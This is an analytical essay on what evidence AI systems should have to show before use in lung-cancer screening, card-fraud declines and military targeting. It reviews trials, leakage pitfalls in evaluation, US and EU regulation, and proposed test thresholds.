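A reader study measures radiologists and software together. *Deep Learning Model with Nodule Indexing Tailored to Early-Stage Lung Cancer Detection* (Schroeder, Cormier and colleagues, January 2026) reports one with 16 American radiologists. Each radiologist read the same 340 CT scans twice, once with the software and once without it, at least a month apart so that they would forget the cases. Comparing each radiologist's two readings keeps differences in skill between radiologists from distorting the result.

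Radiologists' average sensitivity rose from 0.59 without the software to 0.73 with it, while specificity stayed between 0.91 and 0.92. Average reading time fell from 133 seconds to 116. If those sensitivities held, radiologists using the software would find 14 more of every 100 comparable nodules, with almost no extra false alarms.

The software alone had a sensitivity of 0.80, with 1.37 false positives per scan, so radiologists must have rejected some of its correct marks. According to *AI support enhances lung nodule detection*, a summary of the study, they did this particularly when a cancer looked unusual. Automation bias would instead make them too willing to accept the software's marks.

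The main difficulty is the choice of scans. Of the 340, 133 (39%) showed lung cancer, compared with about 1% in screening. Many of the small cancers came from scans taken in early rounds of an American screening trial, in which a tumour was visible in hindsight. This selection makes sense for testing whether software helps with subtle cancers, since a random sample of 340 people would contain only three or four cancers of any kind. But hard cases also leave more room for improvement, and the unaided figure of 0.59 does not show how well radiologists perform in their ordinary work. A radiologist who expects cancer in two scans out of five is also probably quicker to suspect it than one who expects it in one out of a hundred.

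Results also differ between reader studies. In *Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening*, an earlier study with radiologists in the United States and Japan, software significantly improved specificity but not sensitivity. The studies used different programs, readers and cases, so a buyer should want a reader study of the actual product.

### More nodules, but no cancers yet

In *Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Lung Nodule Evaluation on Low-Dose Chest CT in Asymptomatic Individuals*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues randomly assigned 911 people having low-dose CT at Seoul National University Hospital between May and September 2025 to a reading with or without a commercial AI program. Ten chest radiologists read the scans as part of their normal work.

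| | Without AI (464 people) | With AI (447 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Any nodule reported | 32.6% | 52.9% |
| Nodule needing action under US guidelines | 10.3% | 16.9% |
| Follow-up scan recommended | 7.4% | 15.3% |
| Average reading time | 172 seconds | 187 seconds |
| Lung cancers diagnosed | 0 | 0 |

The software clearly changed what radiologists reported, but whether it helped anyone is unknown. It led to about eight more recommendations for a follow-up scan per 100 people. None of the 447 people had a cancer diagnosis by the end of the reported follow-up, a median of about seven months. Doctors often schedule a second scan six or twelve months after the first, so many results would not have been available by then. By the rule of three, finding no cancers among 447 people is also compatible with a true rate as high as 0.7%.

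The people in this trial had booked their own health check-ups, whereas screening patients are selected for high risk. The same extra nodules in heavy smokers would include more cancers. For a low-risk group, though, the trial gives reason for caution about counting extra "actionable" nodules as a benefit. A nodule is actionable if a guideline calls for another scan, and most such nodules are harmless. *Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection*, a review of older tests, covers three reader studies in which radiologists also put more nodules in the actionable categories when they had software. None of the three studies had a way to check whether the additional nodules were malignant.

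The time saving from the American reader study also did not occur in Seoul. Readings there took 15 seconds longer with the software, a difference small enough to be chance. According to AuntMinnie's *AI boosts lung nodule detection but doesn't reduce interpretation time*, the researchers attributed this to the software fitting awkwardly into the hospital's image system and to radiologists looking harder at marks that would affect a real patient.

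### Why a faster report did not mean a faster diagnosis

Some hospitals use software to decide which images a radiologist should read first. LungIMPACT, the largest randomised trial of this idea, involved chest X-rays that family doctors had ordered at five English hospital trusts. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) analysed 93,326 of them. Software called qXR checked every image, but it sent alerts that moved suspicious images up the reading queue only on randomly chosen days.

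Radiologists and reporting radiographers finished their reports after a median of 34 hours on days with alerts and 47 hours on days without. But the median time to a CT scan was 53 days in both groups, and the median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with alerts and 46 without. Cancer stages and waits for treatment were also similar.

Even if all 13 hours saved had carried through to the diagnosis, patients would have waited about 45 and a half days instead of 46. The longer delays came after the X-ray report. In April 2025, the typical wait in England was two days for a report on an X-ray requested by a family doctor and 15 days for a chest CT. In a statement from UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that ran the trial, trial leader Nick Woznitza said the bottleneck was "everything that happens next", including telling the patient and finding a CT slot. The national standard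 is a CT within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, and 477 CT scans across the whole trial met it.

An earlier, smaller study by some of the same researchers shows that faster reports can speed up diagnosis if a CT is available right away. Radiographers read X-rays immediately and sent patients with suspicious ones for a CT the same day. The median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. In LungIMPACT, the alerts moved an image up a list, but hospitals booked the next appointment in the usual way.

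Whoever wrote the report could see the software's marks on every image, with or without an alert, so the trial did not compare AI with no AI and cannot show whether the marks help people spot cancers. It also did not test alerts combined with a guaranteed same-day CT. Woznitza and colleagues call the absence of an effect conclusive, which seems right for the time to CT but a bit strong for the time to diagnosis. With 558 cancers, the 95% confidence interval for time to diagnosis runs from a 17% shorter wait to a 16% longer one.

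The trial did turn up a group of patients whom better use of the marks might help. In 53 people who turned out to have lung cancer, the software had called the X-ray abnormal and the human report had called it normal. Their median wait for a diagnosis was 106 days, against 38 when both called it abnormal. Acting on every such mark would be expensive, however. The software and the report disagreed about 28,261 X-rays. Experts reviewed 26,505 of these and found nothing to act on in 21,511. (The paper's abstract gives 6,750 actionable cases, a figure that seems to include the 1,756 X-rays nobody reviewed.)

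### Larger trials under way

A hospital in Guangzhou is running a trial with 7,294 participants that compares AI-assisted and ordinary reading of CT scans in community health centres. Clinical Trials Finder's *Evaluation of AI-Assisted Versus Conventional Human Reading for Lung Cancer Screening* gives a start date of July 2024. Veeva's *Comparing AI vs human reading for lung cancer screening* describes the trial as cluster-randomised, meaning that researchers assign groups instead of individuals, so the same clinic doesn't have to switch methods from one patient to the next.

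Another trial, with 1,120 participants, will measure lung cancer incidence and deaths as well as accuracy, according to Syfrah, a trial-tracking site. Researchers in Glasgow are running a randomised study of X-ray prioritisation that measures the time to CT among people with lung cancer. PINPOINT, in six European hospitals, looks for nodules on chest CTs that doctors ordered for other reasons. *AI-assisted nodule detection could boost early lung cancer diagnosis* (McNulty, 2026) reports that software flagged 40,954 of 65,344 patients in the pilot phase. Radiologists sent 619 to a follow-up clinic, and ten of them had lung cancer, all at an early stage. The pilot had no comparison group, and the hospitals used the follow-up clinic unevenly, so the next phase has to show whether the programme finds cancers earlier than before.

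None of these trials is likely to settle whether software saves lives. Suppose 1% of participants have cancer and software raises the share of cancers found from 59% to 73%, as it did for nodules in the American reader study. A trial that randomly assigns individuals to be read with or without software would need about 50,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and far more to detect a difference in deaths. At the same 1% rate, about 11 of the 1,120 participants in the trial that will count deaths would have cancer.

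### What regulators ask for

Most software of this kind reaches American hospitals through a route called 510(k), which requires the maker to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market. As Soliman notes, this does not require prospective clinical validation, though makers of detection software usually submit accuracy tests and often a reader study. The comparison keeps out products that are clearly worse than the older device, but it does not establish that the older device helped patients.

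Developers can retrain a model at any time, which complicates regulation. Under a predetermined change control plan, the maker lists the changes it expects to make, the tests each one must pass and the risks involved. The FDA reviews the plan along with the product. As *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains, the maker can then release the updates the plan covers without a new application for each, though some other changes still need one. According to the National Law Review, the first version of this guidance came out in December 2024 and the final one in August 2025.

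A plan might allow retraining for a new scanner, provided that sensitivity on a fixed set of scans stays above 90%. That seems better than leaving a known weakness in place while an application waits. But such updates can quickly make trial results out of date. LungIMPACT used qXR version 4.0 throughout, and by the time of the Sheffield comparison, the version being tested was 4.1.

The FDA's broader advice on AI devices, from design to monitoring after sale, is less settled. *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes a 67-page draft, published in January 2025, that covers the user interface, data and risk management. The FDA later put the final version on its "B-list" of lower-priority planned guidance. It was still a draft when *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance* (Chen, 2026) described it in May 2026. Even final guidance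 of this kind is not legally binding.

European device law sorts products into classes by risk, and an outside body must assess software in all but the lowest class. Makers must provide a clinical evaluation, but diagnostic software doesn't generally need a randomised trial. Of the 16 programs in the review by Antonissen and colleagues, ten had certificates under the current regulation. The other six still relied on an older directive, and two of them were in its lowest class, where makers largely certified their own products. The AI Act's extra duties do not yet apply.

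Health services can set stricter or looser requirements than regulators do. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises on what the health service should use, has declined to recommend any AI product for reading chest X-rays because there is not enough evidence. Germany's 2024 rules for CT screening, by contrast, require computer-assisted detection on every scan.

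### Does clearance require enough?

When software assists a radiologist who reads every scan anyway, there is a reasonable case for not requiring a mortality trial of each product, as long as it helps radiologists find more of the same cancers at the same stage, with few extra false alarms. Large trials in the United States and Europe have already shown that CT screening reduces deaths from lung cancer, and the product would change before a new trial ended.

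Authorisation doesn't reliably show that a program works well. All seven programs in Sheffield had a CE mark, and one of them missed 57 of 72 visible cancers. The Seoul trial used a commercial product but didn't establish whether the product's extra findings were worth having. Authorisation also can't cover local conditions, such as a hospital's slice thickness or its wait for a CT scan. It is a fair minimum for an assistant if hospitals add their own tests, but it is too little for software that reads scans first and closes cases by itself.

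The evidence for having software read scans first is promising but limited. In *The Stockholm Pilot study for Lung cancer Screening (Stockholm PLUS)*, software analysed 990 screening scans and could have removed 49% of them from the radiologists' workload. It missed or underrated 29 scans that doctors had classed as positive or intermediate, but none of the cancers treated during the study was among them. Even if 20 cancers had been treated, missing none would only rule out a miss rate above about 14%.

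### Tests and pass marks

The thresholds below are judgments about what the evidence would support, and no regulator has set them. Where a threshold depends on a calculation, the arithmetic is shown. A program that assists radiologists should pass the first five tests before it is used in patient care.

1. **Outside scans.** The maker tests a frozen version on scans from at least five hospitals and three scanner brands, none of which supplied training data. The software should find at least as many cancers as radiologists reading the same scans unaided, with no scanner brand or patient group more than 5 percentage points below the overall figure. Measuring a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 points takes about 140 cancers, and each group needs roughly that many.

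2. **Scan settings.** Sensitivity should fall by less than 5 points at the thickest slices and lowest dose the hospital uses. In Soliman's test, the model would pass on dose and fail on 5-millimetre slices. Software that fails at a setting should refuse those scans.

3. **Nodule types.** The maker reports solid, part-solid and ground-glass nodules separately by size, along with those near the centre of the chest or touching the lung's lining. For ground-glass nodules over 5 millimetres, the software should match unaided radiologists. For masses of 3 centimetres or more, it should miss none in 300, which supports a miss rate below 1%. The screen should name any type the software can't detect.

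4. **Reader study.** The 95% confidence interval for the gain in sensitivity should lie wholly above zero, and specificity should fall by less than 2 points. Among 10,000 people with a 1% cancer rate, a 2-point fall means 198 more false alarms. A 14-point gain in sensitivity would find 14 more cancers, at a cost of about 14 false alarms each. A 5-point gain would find only five, at about 40 each, so the permitted fall should shrink with the gain, to about 0.7 points in that case.

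5. **Silent trial on site.** The hospital runs the software unseen on 1,000 consecutive scans, plus 100 past cancers. False positives per scan should stay within a quarter of the maker's figure, and sensitivity on the past cancers should be no more than 5 points below it. A hundred cancers can expose a large drop but not a small one.

6. **First year of use.** The hospital introduces the software to some reading sessions at random and follows every patient for two years. Before starting, it sets a limit on extra follow-up scans per extra cancer found, and it could begin with the ratio its screening programme already accepts. For low-risk check-ups like those in Seoul, the software should stay off until a trial shows that the extra scans find cancers.

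7. **Reading first.** Software that closes cases alone should miss at most 5 percentage points more cancers than a radiologist reading the same scans, counting cancers that appear within two years. If the two disagree on a fifth of cancers, showing this takes about 500 cancers, or 50,000 people screened.

8. **Claims of speed.** A maker that promises faster care should show a shorter time to diagnosis in a trial. A shorter time to the report doesn't count.

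9. **Updates.** Each new version repeats the first three tests on scans that the developers have never seen. A fall of more than 2 points in overall sensitivity, or 5 points for any nodule type, should block the release, even if the approved plan covers the change.

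## What should a card-fraud model have to show before it can decline payments?

A bank can test a fraud model much faster than a hospital can test lung-cancer diagnosis software, because the bank handles millions of payments and customers report many frauds within weeks. But a careless test usually gives a better score than the model will achieve in use.

*Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) examined about 77 million online payments by European cardholders from 2013 to 2015. Roughly one payment in 500 was fraudulent in the 2013 data, and one in 400 in the later data. Nobody can count false declines as precisely, because a refused payment never appears on a statement for the customer to dispute. A false decline can lead to a lost sale, a phone call or the loss of the customer's future business.

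### Why a random split flatters the model

Researchers often shuffle their records, train a model on most of them and test it on the rest. With payments, this gives the model help it won't have in use.

Shuffling raises test scores partly because frauds arrive in bursts. Many researchers use a public set of 284,807 European card payments from two days in September 2013, of which 492 were fraudulent. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) reports that 37.5% of consecutive frauds in this set came within 60 seconds of each other. If the frauds had occurred at random times, the figure would be about 16%. Many of the close pairs are probably parts of the same attack, so shuffling can put one part in the training data and a near-copy in the test data. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues removed card numbers from their model's inputs for a similar reason.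 A model could otherwise learn which cards were stolen and score well on later frauds with the same cards, although a real bank would have blocked each card after detecting the first fraud.

Shuffling also lets a model train on December's frauds before it is tested on November's. *ChequeMark* (2026), a study of fraudulent business deposits, acknowledges this problem in its own random split. In tests on company purchasing records, *ERP-RiskBench* (2026) found that random splits raised the models' scores by 0.08 to 0.12 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

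Even a model tested in time order can deteriorate quickly. *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026) describes a model that detects illicit transactions, whose AUC fell from 0.977 on validation data to 0.853 on a later period. Its average precision, which summarises how many alarms are real across different thresholds, fell from 0.925 to 0.537. Some of the drop in average precision must have occurred because illicit transactions were rarer in the later period. Neither the purchasing records nor this network consists of card payments, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over.

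Because frauds are so rare, card-fraud researchers often create artificial ones by blending real examples. If they do this before splitting the data into training and test sets, some test frauds are blends of training frauds. Hayat and Magnier (2025), in *Data Leakage and Deceptive Performance*, found signs of this mistake in many published studies, then made it on purpose with a simple neural network, which reached a sensitivity of 99.9%.

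The popular public dataset covers only two days, and *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that a single snapshot can't reveal change over time. However carefully a bank splits the data, it will learn almost nothing about how a model will perform six months after launch.

### Quick labels come mostly from suspicious payments

In the system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues described, investigators could check about 100 cards a day, calling the cardholders and recording which payments were fraudulent. For everything else, the bank waited for customers to complain, and after a set period it treated undisputed payments as genuine. Fresh labels therefore came almost entirely from cards that the model already suspected. If criminals invented a fraud that the model didn't recognise, nobody would label it until customers noticed.

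Dal Pozzolo and colleagues compared models trained on different labels, assuming a one-week delay for payments that investigators hadn't checked. These are the averages for 2014–15:

| Labels used for training | AUC | Fraudulent cards found per 100 checked |
|---|---|---|
| Every payment, with no delay (impossible in practice) | 0.96 | 30 |
| Every payment, one week late | 0.94 | 25 |
| Investigators' checks only | 0.87 | 32 |
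| Two models, one trained on late labels and one on checks | 0.94 | 37 |

The delay alone reduced the number of stolen cards found from 30 to 25, so a test that assumes labels arrive instantly overstates how many the bank will find. The choice of measure also matters, because the model trained on investigators' checks had by far the lowest AUC but found more stolen cards than the model trained on late labels. AUC measures how well a model ranks all payments, including millions of harmless ones, while investigators see only the payments at the top of the list.

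The same researchers tested a model that they never updated, with a 15-day delay. It found 20 cards per 100 in the 2013 data, against 24 for a model with daily updates. In 2014–15 it found 23, against 24. In one sentence the researchers write that the model without updates did better, but their results table shows the opposite. So this stream drifted, but not dramatically, and the data is too old to show how fast fraud changes now.

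Those models only scored payments that the bank had already authorised, while hand-written rules refused the most obvious frauds in real time. When a model raised a false alarm, an investigator lost some time and the customer got a phone call. A model that declines payments by itself needs stronger evidence, partly because its mistakes are harder to detect. The bank can't check a refused payment by waiting to see if the customer disputes it.

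### Testing in the order that events happened

Suppose a bank has a year of records. It trains the new model on payments from January to June, using only labels that had arrived by 30 June. If a customer reported a June fraud in August, the model can't learn from that report. The bank then tests the model on payments from July to September, but waits until December to count the results, so that most disputes have come in. It should repeat the process with several cut-off dates, because some months are easier than others. In the 2014–15 data, every model found the most stolen cards in February 2015 because there were more to find.

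The inputs must also contain only information that was available at the moment of payment. If "average spending this month" includes purchases made the following week, the model is using information it would not have when deciding on a real payment. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026) describes a money-laundering detector, built on simulated payments, that has to decide within 200 milliseconds. Its developers wrote automated tests for this kind of error and found faults that earlier reviews had missed.

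To compare two models fairly, the bank should let each decline the same number of payments. Suppose the limit is 2,000 declines per million payments. Model A stops 700 frauds averaging $60, and Model B stops 600 averaging $120. If each false decline costs $5, Model A saves $42,000 and costs $6,500 in false declines, leaving $35,500. Model B saves $72,000 and costs $7,000, leaving $65,000. Model B is better, even though it stops fewer frauds and declines more genuine payments. Model A would be better only if each false decline cost more than $300.

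Past payments also contain only the tricks that criminals used against older models. Testers should therefore try to get stolen-card payments past the new model by changing details a thief can control, such as the amount and timing, but not the cardholder's spending history. The bank should measure how much money gets through, because a thief gains little if an altered payment evades the model but steals only a dollar.

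The next step is to run the new model silently on live payments while the old model makes the decisions. This reveals practical faults, such as inputs that arrive too late or scores that take too long. It also gives direct evidence about payments that the new model would decline but the old one approves, because the bank later learns which were fraudulent. The bank gets no such evidence about payments the old model declines.

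A bank can fill that gap by approving a small random sample of low-value payments that it would otherwise decline. Suppose it approves 1,000 payments of $20 each and 14% turn out to be fraudulent, as in the first section's example. The bank loses $2,800 but learns, to within about two percentage points, what share of its declines of such payments are false. That seems a reasonable price, provided the bank bears the loss rather than the cardholders.

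Finally, the bank uses the new model to make decisions for a small, randomly chosen share of cards. Assigning whole cards is better than assigning single payments, because one decision can affect what happens next on the same card. False declines show up fairly soon. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.5% of genuine payments to 0.375%, the bank needs about 44,000 payments in each group. Missed frauds are much rarer, so detecting the same proportional fall, from 200 to 150 per million payments, takes about 1.1 million payments in each group. The bank also has to wait for disputes, so if it expands the release after one good week, it will have tested mostly for false declines.

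### What American regulators ask for

On 17 April 2026, three US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on models. The Federal Reserve issued the new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* as SR 26-2, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it as Bulletin 2026-13.

How much checking a model needs depends on its materiality, which combines exposure (how much the bank's decisions depend on it) with purpose (what the bank uses it for). A bank may do little more than list an immaterial model and monitor its performance. A model that scores every card payment at a large bank would presumably be material.

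A bank generally validates a model before first using it. If the bank urgently needs the model sooner, it should tell the people affected about the model's limits and consider controls, such as restricting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. This exception makes sense for fraud because waiting a month during a new attack may be worse than using an imperfect model. After launch, the bank compares the model's outputs with real outcomes and considers adjusting or rebuilding the model if performance declines. The same principles apply to models from outside vendors, even if the vendors keep their code and data secret.

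The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers ordinary fraud classifiers but excludes generative and agentic AI. It also appears to exclude simple if-then rules, although such rules refused payments in the system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues studied. The guidance defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences" and doesn't mention false declines, so a bank could follow all of it without ever counting them.

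The guidance also sets no enforceable standards. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, though they can still act against illegal or unsound practices.

There is a decent case for this lighter approach. According to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), banks complained that examiners had applied the 2011 guidance too rigidly, especially at small community banks. A fixed cycle of validation and paperwork works poorly for a fraud model because criminals may change tactics between reviews. Banks also have their own incentive to catch fraud, since they often cover the losses.

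The argument against letting banks police themselves is that they do it worst when they most need an outside check. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion piece, says regulators wrote the old guidance after the 2008 crisis, in which banks had relied on bad models that nobody independent had challenged. It mostly objects to leaving generative and agentic AI without a replacement framework. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the regulators plan to ask for comments on banks' use of AI, which is only a first step.

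For ordinary fraud models, the lost detail may matter more. Orrick notes that the new text drops discussions of early-warning measures and of override analysis, which looks at how often staff reverse a model's decisions. The new text also puts less emphasis on separating the people who validate a model from those who build it. A bank that stops tracking reversals loses one of its few ways of spotting false declines. Flexibility is fairly safe for missed frauds, but the guidance is too weak on false declines, which mostly harm people other than the bank.

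### Europe's limit on fraud

European regulators set a number. Online payments in the EU normally require strong customer authentication, meaning two separate proofs of identity, such as a password and a code sent to a phone. A payment firm may skip this step for payments that its software rates as low-risk, but only while its fraud rate stays at or below a limit. The rule, on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, sets these limits for card payments:

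| Largest payment that can skip authentication | Highest permitted fraud rate |
|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% |
| €250 | 0.06% |
| €500 | 0.01% |

The fraud rate is the value of fraudulent remote card payments divided by the value of all remote card payments over 90 days. It includes payments that went through authentication and fraudulent payments whose money the firm later recovered. The strictest limit is 10 cents of fraud for every €1,000 of payments. Each exempt payment must also pass a real-time check for warning signs such as malware or an abnormal location.

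A firm that exceeds a limit must tell its regulator immediately and explain how it will bring the rate down. If it stays above the limit for two consecutive quarters, it loses the exemption for that payment size. It can use the exemption again after one quarter at or below the limit, once it has given the regulator evidence of the improvement.

This is a good model for regulation in some ways. The EU measures the result, so it doesn't have to judge how a firm's software works, and the penalty follows automatically. The penalty is also proportionate, since the firm can keep taking payments but has to ask more customers for a second proof. The weakness is that a firm can exceed the limit for six months before it loses the exemption, and some frauds from those months may be discovered even later.

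The rule also does not count false declines. Suppose a firm handles €100 million in payments, of which €140,000 is fraudulent, a rate of 0.14%. It then refuses another €200,000 of suspicious payments, of which only €15,000 is fraudulent. Its rate falls to about 0.125% and it keeps the exemption for payments up to €100, but it has refused €185,000 of genuine purchases. The firm could have asked those customers for a code instead, but the fraud rate gives it no incentive to do so.

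The EU is close to replacing the law behind this rule. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) reports that the Council of the EU adopted its position on a new Payment Services Regulation in October, and that the European Parliament is due to vote around 14 December. If the regulation passes, most of it will apply from late 2028 at the earliest. Under the Council's April 2026 text, the European Banking Authority (EBA) would set the new conditions for low-risk payments, including how firms calculate fraud rates, and would have to balance fraud risk against customers' experience, particularly for small payments. An unusual payment order would not, by itself, be an objective reason to suspect fraud. Firms would have to report refunded frauds and refused refunds every year, but not false declines.

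### Should false declines have a limit too?

A limit on fraud with no limit on false declines pushes firms towards declining too many legitimate payments. Customers can't easily correct this by switching banks, because they have no way to compare false-decline rates before choosing a card.

The strongest objection to a limit on false declines is that it would be hard to apply in practice. Suppose a bank declines 10,000 payments and asks the customers whether they were genuine. If 4,000 say yes, 1,000 say no and 5,000 don't answer, the share of false declines could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. A bank could also meet the limit just by making it harder for customers to complain, and a strict limit could force it to approve risky payments during a sudden attack.

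Regulators should therefore start by requiring banks to publish false-decline rates, estimated partly from random samples like the one described above. The EBA might be able to include these rates in the reporting standards it would write under the new regulation. After a few years of data, regulators could set a rate above which a bank must explain itself, making allowances for attacks.

An average false-decline rate is not enough, because some customers' genuine payments are probably declined more often than others'. Fraud models rely on past spending, so they have less data on new customers and are more likely to misjudge people who travel or have just moved. If new customers make a tenth of a bank's genuine payments, an overall false-decline rate of 0.25% could mean 1% for new customers and 0.17% for everyone else. Customers without smartphones may be unable to confirm a doubtful payment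 if the bank checks only through an app. The planned EU regulation would require firms to offer alternatives.

Some differences in decline rates between groups may reflect real differences in fraud, so the bank should compare how often the model declines genuine payments in each group. It should also ask whether asking customers for a code or giving the model a better input would reduce the gap. Any large bank has enough payments to detect a difference between rates of 0.5% and 0.25%, which takes about 9,400 genuine payments from each group, or more if many come from the same customers.

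### What to require before launch

No regulator publishes pass marks like these, and a bank would need to adjust them to its own losses.

1. **Time order.** The bank tests the model at four or more cut-off dates, training only on labels that had arrived by each date. At the same number of declines, the new model should save more money than the current one, after subtracting the cost of false declines, in at least three of the four periods.

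2. **Inputs.** Staff recompute the inputs for 3,000 random payments using only information that existed at the time. Finding no mismatch supports an error rate below one in 1,000.

3. **Calibration.** Of payments that the model scores at about 5%, between 4% and 6% should be fraudulent. Checking this takes about 1,800 payments at that score.

4. **Manipulation.** Testers who didn't build the model try to get payments past it. They should not be able to steal more per card than they can with the current model.

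5. **Silent running.** The model scores all live payments for at least four weeks, and the bank then waits for disputes. The number of payments it would have declined should be within 10% of the number that the earlier tests predicted.

6. **Small release.** The model decides for 1% of cards, chosen at random. The bank returns to the old model if false declines rise by a quarter, and expands the release only after about a million payments and another wait for disputes.

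7. **Groups.** The bank reports false declines by age, region, length of custom and access to a smartphone. If any group's rate is more than twice the overall rate, the bank fixes the cause or offers those customers another way to confirm payments before it expands the release.

8. **Vendor models.** A model from an outside company passes the same tests on the bank's own payments. If the vendor won't allow this, the model may raise alerts for investigators but should not decline payments.

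## What should a targeting system have to show before it is used in combat?

An army can't try out strikes the way a bank tries out a new fraud model, so most of its evidence about a targeting system has to come from test ranges, exercises and old recordings, none of which closely resembles a war.

### What needs testing

A strike can go wrong even if the software recognises its target correctly. In an invented example, suppose that 95% of the objects a system nominates as launchers are launchers, that the recorded location is right for 98% of them, and that 90% are still there when the weapon arrives. If these errors are independent, only 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.90, or about 84%, of the strikes will hit a launcher. The largest of the three errors comes from outdated information, which a test of image recognition would not measure.

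A targeting system has to recognize targets in the weather, season and terrain of the campaign where it will be used. If software finds 90% of vehicles in clear weather but 40% in snow, and a tenth of the test pictures show snow, its average is 85%. In a campaign fought in snow, it would miss 60% of the vehicles. Buyers therefore need separate results for snow, dust, darkness, forest and city streets, and for each type of sensor.

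Decoys can make a good system much less reliable. In the first section's example, software examined 10,000 objects and nominated 95 real military objects and 99 harmless ones. If the enemy adds 200 dummy launchers, each with an 80% chance of being nominated, the software will make about 160 more false nominations. Specificity falls only from 99% to 97.4%, but the share of nominations that are real falls from 49% to 27%. Striking a decoy mostly wastes ammunition. Camouflage can be worse for civilians. If the enemy hides launchers inside delivery trucks, the software may find them only by flagging trucks in general, most of which are making ordinary deliveries.

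Intelligence goes out of date at different rates. A tank column moving at 40 kilometres an hour can be 13 kilometres away after 20 minutes, which leaves more than 500 square kilometres to search. A building does not move, but a barracks can become a clinic without its database entry being updated. Testers can plant outdated and contradictory records in an exercise and count how many lead to an approved strike.

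They should also check whether sources that agree are independent. The Pentagon's April 2026 targeting doctrine anticipates AI comparing data from several platforms to corroborate it, according to the Bloomberg story that NDTV published. Some targeting experts also hope that automatic checks against public sites such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for people to review. Both ideas seem useful, but two databases that copied the same old entry will agree, and a drone and a satellite that both show only a roof can't confirm what happens underneath.

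Jamming blocks radio signals, and spoofing imitates them. A drone that receives false navigation signals may correctly recognise a tank but be on the wrong side of a border. According to Just Security, operators in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, chose the targets on their screens, but the drones could adjust their course and identify targets after losing the radio link. Testers of a weapon like this need to cut the link at many different moments, including just after a civilian bus comes into view.

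The final test should cover the whole team of people and software, working at the speed of a real operation. If four officers split 80 nominations an hour, they have three minutes to review each one. An exercise that allows 20 minutes per nomination reveals little about how well they would review them in three. Under the new doctrine, AI is expected to increase the tempo of operations, so testers should include rates well above today's.

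Outsiders have little evidence on how systems perform in any of these tests. In 2023, a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon (DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*). Some informed opinion is public, but it can't replace error rates. For example, Kateryna Bondar, a former Ukrainian adviser now at a Washington think tank, has said that autonomous drone technology remains short of its promise (Defense Daily's *Former Ukrainian Adviser Says Drones Still Lack Full Autonomy*).

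### Why past results are a weak guide

Good test data are scarce because armies hide their newest equipment and classify much of what they learn about other armies' equipment. A developer may have thousands of video frames of the same dozen vehicles, which provide only about a dozen independent trials. Tests on ranges use friendly vehicles and mock-ups, usually without rubble, refugees or smoke. Simulators can reproduce any weather, but only with the effects their programmers thought to include.

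War produces more data but few reliable labels. Analysts may be unable to tell from overhead images what kind of vehicle a burnt-out wreck was, and most missed targets go uncounted.

The enemy will also adapt. Once its commanders notice which vehicles the drones find, they will cover those vehicles, move them or build decoys. Criminals adapt to fraud models in the same way, but a bank gets thousands of new labelled examples every month to retrain on, while an army may get only a handful. Even 3,000 successful trials don't show how the system will handle a trick the enemy invents the following week, and a successful first month in combat may prompt the enemy to invent one.

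Armies can respond to enemy deception by hiring a red team, a group whose job is to defeat the system. The team should have time, money and knowledge of how the software works. Test results should also expire, and those for recognition should expire sooner than those for the airframe or the engine.

The Pentagon's Project Agincourt, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set up in September 2026 to speed up the adoption of autonomous systems, will judge those systems by their performance in competitions, exercises and combat, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. This should quickly eliminate products that don't work as advertised. But combat is a better test of whether a weapon hits its target than of whether it chose the right target. From the air, a strike on a misidentified house can look like a success until someone visits the site, and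 by then the people inside will have been harmed by a system that was still being tested.

### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The main US rules are in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense policy on autonomy in weapons. Section 3 covers testing of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, however the military buys them. Developers must carry out verification (checking that the system meets its specification) and validation (checking that it does what its users need). Testing must continue from development through realistic operational trials, and it must account for an enemy who adapts and takes practical countermeasures.

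Testers also have to look for unexpected behaviour when components interact, probe the system with cyberattacks, and confirm that its software can be reprogrammed quickly on new data. After the first operational tests, any change needs further testing to show that it hasn't weakened a critical safety feature. The military service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in the environment that call for new tests.

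The directive sets no maximum error rate. It asks developers to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still completing the mission, and assigns the Pentagon's research chief to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive lacks specific testing protocols for AI. That criticism is fair, though the directive does require AI components to pass rigorous tests. Two programmes could meet the same wording with very different amounts of evidence.

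Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before they are made available for operational use. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest US military officer, take part in both reviews. The third official is the research chief in the first review and the acquisition chief in the second.

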